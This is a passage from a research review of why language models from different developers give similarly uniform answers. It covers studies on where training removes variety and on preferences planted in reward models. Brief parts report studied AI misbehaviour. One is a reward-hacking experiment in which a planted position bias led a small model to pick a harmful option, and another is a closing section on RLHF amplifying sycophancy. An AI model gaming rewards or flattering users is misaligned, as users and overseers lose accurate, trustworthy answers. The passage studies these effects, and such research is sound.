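The models' individual ideas were about as original as the people's by an automatic measure, so a user of one model might not notice anything missing. The one-word comparison matters because models may phrase their ideas alike. It roughly halves the gap between models and people, which suggests that shared phrasing or length produced a good part of it, but the remaining gap is large. Wenger and Kenett also checked that their volunteers were about as varied as people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

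Volunteers in such studies follow the same instructions as the models, which may make people look more alike than they usually are. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, instead compared the choices of 18 models with passages that readers of 120 web documents had highlighted for their own reasons. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as readers did, but 28 of the 153 pairs agreed less than readers. This design has the opposite weakness, because readers with different purposes will mark different passages, while the models all had the same task.

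### Whether newer models are more alike

Nakayashiki and Watanabe found more agreement among recent models. On their scale, agreement was 0.040 between readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The smallest models agreed no more than readers did.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for the same trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared each model only with models that other companies released around the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 prompts from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Newer models' answers may also have become more alike in length and layout, which would reduce embedding distance without any change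 in their ideas.

One-word answers avoid that problem and give a more mixed result. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional with successive releases, but several recent Claude models became less so. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

### Judgments and opinions

Several studies from 2026 compare models with people on contested questions, where agreement matters more than it does for trees.

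Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models what would be legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They put the same questions to about half of the 500 people they recruited. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 questions. The researchers measured spread as the median distance from the middle answer, and they list it for 22 questions. By this measure, the models' answers were less spread out than people's on 13 questions, more spread out on five and equally spread out on four.

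Most models answered 24 hours to the landlord question, perhaps because they were recalling a common rule instead of judging the case. The models disagreed far more than people did about how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, with a spread of 60 days compared with 8 for people. The models' middle answer was 90 days, while people's was 10. Models' answers can therefore vary more than people's while mostly differing from them in the same direction.

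On several questions, the models' answers favoured companies more than people's did. The models' median answer for the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, compared with 15% for people. Their median answer for how long an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor was 12 months, compared with 6 for people. A quirk shared by evaluators could cause these differences, but so could pretraining text about what companies and courts usually do.

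An average can also hide the loss of opposing views. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 model set-ups to divide 100 points among the claimants in 42 ownership disputes. On a scale where 1 means identical divisions, the average similarity was 0.70 between two people, 0.70 between a person and a model, and 0.83 between two models. People split into distinct camps in 14 disputes, and models in only 5.

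In one dispute, someone forges a sword from another person's iron. One group of people gave the smith about 14 of 100 points and a larger group gave about 70, and the models also gave 70. In a dispute over a shared tent, one group gave the buyer about 51 points and the other gave all 100. The models gave 70, which matched neither group. In general, the models also divided the points more evenly than people did, so a shared tendency to compromise probably explains part of why their answers are alike. But the models sometimes disagreed with each other when people mostly agreed. In another dispute, one person uncovered a piece of amber, a wave carried it off, and a second person later picked it up. People mostly gave the second person all the points, while the models split into two groups that gave that person about 40 and 70.

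*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested broader beliefs by giving eight models a questionnaire that 5,171 people had answered. It measures how far someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' scores were closer together than the people's and lower on average on all four scales. On a second survey, about matters such as human nature, morality and authority, the models agreed on around half of 119 positions. No human results exist for that survey, so we can't tell whether people would agree more or less often.

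The political comparisons have the same gap, since neither of the two studies here compares the models with the spread of opinion among voters. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven fell between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The models usually ended up near the middle of the country's party politics, although Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Grok's results suggest that a developer can move a model away from the position its competitors share.

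### From likeness to its cause

Independent quirks in evaluators would not lead models from 20 developers to the same tree, oak, so the agreement needs a common cause. That cause could be a quirk that evaluators share, similar pretraining text, or training on the output of the same models. Comparing finished models cannot show whether evaluators were responsible.

Comparisons within one company's range of models also suggest a cause shared across companies. Wenger and Kenett found an average distance of 0.441 among five Llama models on the unusual-uses test, and 0.445 among models from different companies. Five models are too few to rule out a modest difference. In the census, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than Parikh's statistical model predicted, but nearly every family shared the favourite answers.

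Pretraining alone cannot explain how much models differ in their conformity. Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and the later V3.2, share a base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the census's 96 categories and V3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek's training after the base model must have caused the difference, but it involved more than a change of evaluator. How a company runs a finished model also matters. When Parikh switched off step-by-step reasoning in the 25 models that allowed it, their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, which means their answers became less conventional.

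Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave their questionnaire to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to the version that Meta trained as an assistant. The base model scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive. The assistant scored lower on all three, close to the other companies' models. Meta's training included SFT and preference optimization, so either could be the cause.

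Researchers could look for a more direct link by combining the census with the exhaustive token search that Christian and colleagues used on reward models. The search would show whether reward models from different developers all score "oak" highest for the prompt "Name a tree". If many of them scored "maple" or "willow" just as high, evaluators would be an unlikely source of the released models' tendency to answer "oak". If they all scored "oak" highest, the cause would remain uncertain, because the high score could come from the base models on which the reward models were built.

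## At which stage of training variety is lost

Comparing successive versions of one model can show when its answers lost variety. Some developers publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts, collect many answers from each, and measure how much the answers differ. If the answers have already become alike after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator in the next stage can't have caused the loss of variety.

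Most companies release only the finished model, so nearly all of this evidence comes from a few open model families, mainly Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI.

Early work suggested that variety is lost when models are trained on evaluators' preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than those trained with SFT alone, but their answers were significantly less varied, both when one prompt was repeated and across different prompts. Because the comparison starts from SFT, it doesn't measure any variety that SFT itself removed.

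### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model in their comparison. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from news summaries to short stories, with 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure of variety is 1 minus the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt.

The checkpoints form three lines that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers compared only the final answers. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. Models in the RL-Zero line go from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

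| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, while 16 from either finished assistant were equivalent to about 1.8.

In both assistant lines, the largest loss comes at SFT. But the Instruct line began its SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. Only 38% of the variety remained at that point, and training on a broader set of examples raised this to 62%. DPO then removed 23 points, more than a third of the remaining variety and nearly all of what the second round of SFT had restored. DPO may have removed little in the Think line only because SFT had left little to remove.

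These stages are also a poor test of evaluators' tastes. *Olmo 3*'s Think line learned from pairs that set an answer from Qwen3-32B against one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reused the pairs. The larger model's answer is usually better, so such pairs teach little about choosing between equally good answers. The reinforcement learning at the end of both lines relied on automatic checks. Only the Instruct line's DPO data included pairs that a GPT model had judged, and the largest loss of variety after SFT occurred at that stage. But the Instruct line also had more variety left to lose, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop the judge caused.

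The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning does not have to make a model uniform. But these models kept their variety partly because they had changed so little. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, and a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred them only about half the time. The RL-Zero model trained with general rewards was an exception to the average on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, where it lost half its variety and the judge preferred its answers 77% of the time.

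### Where the loss falls on open questions

The averages mix tasks on which variety matters with tasks on which it hardly does. These are the Instruct line's results on four of them, again as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about values (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Short stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
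| Questions that invite a common misconception | −8 | −48 | −12 |

The large average loss of variety at DPO comes mostly from summaries, some of the mathematics and code tasks, and factual questions. On stories and questions about values, where a shared taste would matter most, SFT removed far more variety than DPO did. On the value questions, DPO still removed about a third of the variety that SFT had left.

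PRISM is a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, many about contested topics. Both finished assistants kept only 22% of the base model's variety on these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they always took the same side.

Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a program that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions between a model's answers outweigh agreement. The base model scored 1.09 on PRISM and the finished Think model 1.04, so Think's answers still contradicted one another even though they looked much more alike. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different points of view or incoherence. In the Instruct line, the score was 0.93 after SFT and 0.97 after DPO. By this measure, too, disagreement fell during SFT, and it rose slightly during DPO.

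### Wrong answers and narrower right ones

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate this from variety lost among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the correct answers would stay as varied as before, so a loss of variety among them would mean that training had also narrowed the model.

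Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss of variety on one programming test, 38% on another, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on requests with checkable format rules. The format task is the most like a request for a metaphor, since thousands of different texts can satisfy a word limit. But any answer that obeyed the rules counted as correct, even if it was dull or confused, so some of that 83% may still be the removal of bad writing.

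Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count variety only among good answers and reach a more favourable view of preference optimization. By this measure, preference-tuned models can show more variety than base and SFT models, a result cited by Karouzos and colleagues and later by Fortier, Chen and West.

Shypula and colleagues' result is compatible with a model narrowing a great deal. Suppose a base model writes 50 metaphors, of which 10 are usable and contain eight different images. A tuned model also writes 50, of which 48 are usable and contain 12 images. The tuned model gives its user more good ideas, but each image appears four times on average in its usable answers, while the base model's images hardly repeat. The result is a reason not to treat base models as the ideal, but it does not rule out a shared favourite among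 the good answers.

### How early models settle on the same answers

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 on the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly.

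A score of 0.7 means little by itself, since answers to the same prompt score about that even when their ideas differ. Comparing the stages is more useful. Fortier and colleagues ranked the 100 prompts by how uniform the answers were at each stage, and the rankings hardly changed from one stage to the next, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

The researchers conclude that later stages don't change which prompts produce uniform answers. But the ranking doesn't show what those answers were. If an evaluator's preferences moved a model from writing about rivers in 80% of its answers to writing about thieves in 80%, the time prompt would keep its place in the ranking.

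Parikh measured the choice of answer directly by giving checkpoints of three open models the census's requests for one-word answers. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer among the 105 released models, such as "oak" when asked for a tree.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
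| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT again produces the largest change, this time on a measure of convergence across models, not only narrowing within one. DPO moved the two OLMo models' answers slightly closer to those of the other models and Tülu's slightly further away.

Some studies attribute more of the loss to preference optimization than to SFT. Parikh cites a paper by Liu that places the narrowing within a single model mainly at that stage, and Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of story writing by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which DPO, a preference optimization method, caused the steepest drop in variety.

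*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) followed an open recipe that included reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for training against a reward model. It measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text, while the models wrote stories. SFT caused the largest drop. DPO then lowered the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO lowered it from 2.35 to 2.19. These small drops compound over the length of a text. At 2.17 plausible tokens per step instead of 2.35, the number of plausible 100-token texts is nearly 3,000 times smaller. Most of those texts would differ in phrasing and not in plot, so the number of lost story ideas must be far lower.

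### Favourites that base models already have

Part of the change from base model to SFT is the model learning to answer at all. Parikh avoided this problem by reading the base models' probabilities instead of sampling their answers. For each category, Parikh took about six answers that released models often give and checked which one the base model assigned the highest probability. That answer was also the released models' most common answer in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance.

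SFT did not raise that proportion, but in the largest model it raised the favourite's share of the six candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%. The preference for oak evidently existed before the model learned to answer questions, and SFT made the model act on it more often.

Fortier and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the prompt. They had three base models continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, comparing time to things such as a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the text, as a chatbot might begin its reply. The table shows each base model's most common image for each of five topics with this opening, out of 100 completions.

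| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three base models each had strong favourites on the topic of time, even though no reward model had trained them. This is a serious problem for the claim that evaluators create the narrowing. The evidence that the models converge is more mixed. All three shared a favourite on only two topics, although their favourite images of hope (a light, a candle and a lighthouse) were closely related.

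Two of the three base models preferred the thief as a metaphor for time, while the river appeared in about 90% of the answers from the 43 released models that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed. Later training may have moved some models from the thief to the river, making them more alike than their base models were. The prompt's wording could also explain the difference, because when Fortier and colleagues put nature-themed example metaphors before the request, the base model produced images such as mist and seeds.

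The researchers also tested how easily SFT can change a favourite. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors that avoided the five topics. This was enough to bring out a preferred image for every topic except hope, though none of those images appeared in the training examples. An evaluator still had some influence, because the researchers used a reward model's scores to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

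They then added one metaphor per topic. When it used the image the model already used most, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. Odd food metaphors had no effect. After training on a single example that called time a sandwich, the model never called time a sandwich and wrote about a river 48% of the time.

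Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one. Their follow-up is evidence against the second claim, because five to seven copies of the same food example got the model to use that odd image as a metaphor for time. Those copies made up less than 1% of a small training set, and commercial SFT sets are large enough to repeat an image many more times. The experiment shows that a familiar image needs less repetition than an odd one, but not that SFT data are harmless.

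### When models acquire opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for opinions in *Value Drifts*. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, five times each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92.

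The SFT data largely determined the result. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a set of machine-written examples, 67% of which took a supportive stance. Training the same model on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15.

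Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a position on immigration. The models picked one up while learning to follow instructions.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tests this more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of Republican and Democratic material. After SFT, the model's score for agreement with the Democratic side was 0.00 when none of the material was Democratic, 0.51 when half was, and 0.98 when all of it was. The even mixture left the model balanced between the parties, which suggests that SFT does not have to favour whichever side is already ahead.

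Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two popular collections of preference data. They report that this changed the models' stances little or not at all, but some of their figures show sizable shifts. After training on one collection, UltraFeedback, support on immigration rose by 0.02 with DPO, 0.11 with PPO and 0.18 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. The SimPO increase is larger than the shift that SFT on Alpaca produced. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The effects of preference optimization were usually smaller than the largest effects of SFT.

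When the researchers classified the preference pairs, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. This helps explain why preference data don't move opinions more. The audits suggest that an evaluator may favour one political side, but it can't pass that preference on through pairs in which both answers take the same side. Such pairs could still teach a style.

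To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the same side as preferred throughout. When DPO rewarded support, the small Llama model's support on immigration rose by 0.53. When it rewarded opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it produced few opposing answers after SFT for DPO to reinforce. SimPO produced a smaller shift of 0.15 towards support.

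PPO changed almost nothing, even with these data. Support moved by 0.00 when training rewarded support and by −0.02 when training rewarded opposition. Weakening the KL penalty let the model move further, in line with the ratio rule. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's opinions, but only if the answers differ in opinion and the penalty is weak enough to let the model follow the scores.

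### Words and layout

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that RLHF does not make models' style worse. The study counts 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the writing of 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained for a separate experiment. It divides each feature's frequency in a model's writing by its frequency in a large collection of mostly human text, then averages the 24 ratios.

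The argument about RLHF rests on four pairs of base and instruction-trained models:

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruction-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Three of the four models moved further from ordinary writing. The average increase across all four pairs was 373%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Mahapatra reads this as evidence that alignment training doesn't worsen the problem. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because one extreme feature can dominate the average of 24 ratios. OLMo's instruction-trained version used headings about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, which alone contributes 87 points to its average of 104.6. With that much spread between features, even a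 large general increase could fail to reach significance. Also, only the two Llama models had been through RLHF, and they moved in opposite directions.

Evaluators may not be the source of models' well-known overuse of "delve into". The phrase was most frequent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on evaluators' preferences, at about 178 times its frequency in the comparison text. Juzek and Ward found that instruction training raised the frequency of many such words in a related Llama model, so pretraining and later training may both contribute. Meta's pretraining text could also contain writing by earlier chatbots, which the comparison text largely lacks.

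Assistant training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays. Formatting marks such as headings and bullet points fell from 28 to 5, and em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words, only about four in total, to none. Still, the paper reports 14 em dashes per 1,000 words for an OpenAI model, so companies' training seems to push this habit in different directions, which would make their models less alike.

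### Whether the taste enters through the examples

These results are good evidence that evaluators are not the main direct cause of lost variety. In most of the open models, answers were already very similar after SFT, before preference optimization began. Base models have many of the same favourites, and common preference datasets contain little about opinions. On this evidence, a company that replaced its evaluator but kept its SFT data would probably still get a model with rather uniform answers.

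The argument is incomplete because the examples used in SFT often come from other assistants. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples for Olmo 3's Think line, and much of the Instruct line's data came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 also wrote WildChat's neutral answers, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had been through RLHF. If an evaluator trained a teacher model to prefer one kind of answer, the teacher's examples would reflect that preference, and a student could learn it during SFT. A study of the student's checkpoints would then attribute the preference to SFT, even though it began with an evaluator at another company.

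This is an inference that none of these studies has tested in full. The goblin episode at OpenAI shows that this can happen, since a habit that a reward signal had encouraged in one model appeared in the SFT data for a later one.

Parikh partly traced how "serendipity" became the released models' most common answer when they are asked to pick a word. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 tries. After SFT, it was the top answer, at 14%. The word is rare in the SFT data, appearing in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. But some of those examples include a random-word tool that a language model made up, and "serendipity" is the word the tool returns most often.

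Nobody has shown that those examples caused the habit, or that an evaluator led the model that wrote them to use the word so often. The later stages of OLMo's own training reduced this particular habit. DPO cut the share from 14% to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

Teacher models can also be narrow for reasons unrelated to evaluators, such as their own pretraining. And learning from other models does not always make a student model conventional. DeepSeek-V3.2's lineage includes training on machine-written reasoning, yet it was the third most unusual of the 105 models in Parikh's census.

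Replacing machine-written examples with human ones is evidently not enough to restore human variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested this on teachers' feedback, using human texts as the examples for SFT and as the preferred answers for DPO. The gains in variety were generally small, except with SFT on essay feedback. There the model asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human ones, and its vocabulary became more repetitive. SFT can therefore exaggerate a pattern without any evaluator ranking the answers.

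Parikh proposes testing the data route directly by training the same base model with and without the machine-written examples that contain "serendipity". This would show whether the examples spread the habit, but not whether an evaluator started it. To find that out, researchers could train three copies of a base model on answers to the same requests. The first copy would learn from answers written by people, the second from answers a teacher model wrote before its preference optimization, and the third from answers the same teacher wrote afterwards. If only the third copy picked up the favourites of the teacher's evaluator, the examples would have passed on that evaluator's taste. If all three copies settled on the same answers, pretraining would be the likelier source.

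The opening "Sure! Happy to help." may bring out a chatbot's favourites because the base model's pretraining data included chatbots' replies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama, and describes OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative. Researchers could test this by giving davinci-002 the same opening and five topics. If it also produced rivers, thieves and shadows, those favourites would almost certainly come from human writing.

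## What happens when the evaluator is changed

Researchers can test whether an evaluator's taste causes a model's habits by training one starting model twice, with the same prompts and algorithm, against two evaluators that differ in a single preference. If only one of the trained models picks up the habit, the evaluator's preference caused it. Comparing one model before and after training gives weaker evidence, because its answers can change for other reasons, such as the drift towards already common answers that Sinha and colleagues describe. Bhatia and colleagues ran the stronger test for opinions, using synthetic preference pairs to shift a small model's stance on immigration. Most other tests like this concern format.

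### Planting a taste for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer particular formats. They took 71,600 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4 and removed those containing the format being tested. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs that differed only in that format.

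| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to move a reward model from no preference about lists to choosing the list in seven out of ten pairs. Creating a preference for bold text took more examples, and the first change in the bold text column may be chance, since a result on 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

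So few pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. The researchers had also deleted the ordinary pairs that might have taught the opposite preference. In a normal dataset, formatted answers are chosen or rejected for many reasons, so a hundred careless labels could have much less effect.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO at β = 0.1, using four reward models, one with no added preference, one with an added preference for bold text, one for lists, and one for both. For each of about 59,000 prompts, the language model wrote five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. Adding the preference for bold text to the reward model led the language model to use more bold text than it did without an added preference, and adding both preferences led it to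 use more of both formats. Only the evaluator differed between runs, so this is direct evidence that an evaluator's preferences pass into the model.

But all four trained models used more bold text and lists than the starting model, including the one whose reward model had no planted preference. That reward model gave an answer almost the same score with or without a list. Perhaps the answers it scored highest for their content also tended to have lists.

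The starting model in that experiment already used a lot of formatting. For a second experiment, the researchers chose a Llama 3 model that had only been through SFT and rarely used bold text. They trained it with the reward model that had both planted tastes. They compared the result with two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point using their own reward models.

| Training method | Reward model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
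|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | Planted | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Planted | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Another group's | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO | Planted | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| PPO | Another group's | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Offline DPO learns from answers that the starting model wrote. Iterative DPO collects new answers from the partly trained model after each round, and it raised the use of bold text far more. This may be because the evaluator gets more chances to reward bold text as it becomes more common. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text, fewer than 2% of independent sets of five include such an answer. Once 27% of answers contain it, about four in five sets do.

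The table does not show that the planted taste caused the increase in bold text, because the researchers report no run from this starting model with their unplanted reward model. Another group's reward model went with more bold text than the planted one under iterative DPO, and less under PPO. The difference was about 15 percentage points in both cases, but the groups' training runs may have differed in other ways.

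An ordinary public reward model can also have a stronger preference than one with planted preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested seven evaluators on pairs of answers, one with a format such as bold text or emojis and one without. One evaluator, FsfairX, chose bold text 95.5% of the time, compared with 83% for the reward model with both planted preferences. Six of the seven favoured bold text, but the rate at which they chose answers with emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. Companies that picked different evaluators from this group would probably all push their models towards bold text, but some would push them towards emojis and others away from them.

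The opposite experiment, removing a preference from a reward model and then training a language model on its scores, has been only partly done. Zhang and colleagues reduced a reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to about 55%, and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%. They used a repaired reward model to re-rank existing language models, but don't report training one on its scores.

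### Other planted tastes

A planted preference can spread beyond the task on which a model learned it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small models on mathematics questions with a planted advantage for the option labelled A. Several then chose A unusually often on general-knowledge questions outside their training, while control models trained without the advantage did not. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked a harmful option in 84% of samples when it was labelled A and in none when it was labelled B. The control model almost never picked it in either position. That test used a single prompt, but the option's text was the same in both positions, so a learned preference for its content can't explain the difference.

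Some habits grow during training without being rewarded. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examined how a model's answers to moral dilemmas changed when it was trained on rewards from its own judgments. The answers moved from weighing considerations to giving verdicts. Of the features of wording that changed consistently, half had a statistically clear link with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. The reward favoured words of necessity, such as "must", more than any other feature. Bullet points became more common although the reward slightly disfavoured them, so an auditor who knew only the evaluator's preferences would have predicted that they would become less common.

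Removing one preference from the reward can make another matter more. Length was one of the first preferences that researchers noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier work by Singhal and colleagues that found a correlation between the length of answers and raters' preferences, and developers have since tried penalising length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that including a length penalty in the reward during GRPO training made answers shorter but also made the model overconfident. Its accuracy held up on multiple-choice questions but fell when it wrote free-form answers.

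### One starting model, several evaluators

No published study appears to have trained the same starting model separately against reward models from several developers and then compared the wording or opinions of the resulting models. Such an experiment would show whether different companies' evaluators make models more alike or more different. Several studies have done similar training but measured something else.

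*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several language models against four public reward models and compared how much reward each one gained. The best reward model depended on the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained same-sized models against evaluators with and without special training for the job, and rated the quality of the answers. Neither comparison shows whether the trained models wrote differently.

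Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) came closer in *PoEM*. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 20 rewards that a program could calculate, for qualities such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. They then compared how training had changed each copy's log-probabilities for the same answers. By the ratio rule, perfectly trained copies would differ in as many independent ways as their rewards do. The real copies differed in about half as many.

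Training may therefore make models more alike than their evaluators are. If so, even evaluators with unrelated quirks could cause some convergence, contrary to the calculation for perfectly trained models. However, the shared changes could be side effects that a reader would never notice, and the copies all started from the same model, unlike rival companies' products.

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained the model against ten public reward models from different groups, to predict the effect of a new reward. Giving the ten resulting models Parikh's one-word requests would provide much of the missing experiment. The experiment would also need repeated training runs with the same reward model, to measure how much two models differ by chance.

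To study taste in research ideas, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had three language models from different companies and two PhD students rate the same 2,000 ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each judge's ratings, always starting from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as each judge.

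| Judge | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained on student 1 | Trained on student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 76 | 77 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84 | 92 | 91 | 71 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 72 | 60 |
| Student 1 | 67 | 60 | 54 | 77 | 75 |
| Student 2 | 62 | 53 | 46 | 75 | 80 |

The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Claude's preferences about as well as Gemini's, and the one trained on Claude's ratings did the same in reverse, although Google and Anthropic are competitors. Both predicted the students' preferences much less well. The fourth link of the claim requires this pattern.

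Part of the agreement among the language models may come from their instructions. The models used shared guidelines to score seven aspects of each idea, such as novelty and feasibility, and the researchers added up the scores, while the students gave each idea a single overall rating. Two students are also too few to represent human taste in research.

Gu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B separately against each reward model. Each of the three language-model judges preferred ideas from the model trained on its own ratings to ideas from either model trained on another judge's ratings. If these six comparisons were independent coin tosses, all six would come out this way about 1.6% of the time. Even evaluators with very similar tastes can apparently produce detectably different models. The experiment provides little evidence about style, because another model rewrote each idea in neutral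 language before the reward model scored it.

### When training amplifies agreement with the user

Different companies' models can share the habit of agreeing with each user, though this habit does not lead a model to one opinion. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training strengthens it.

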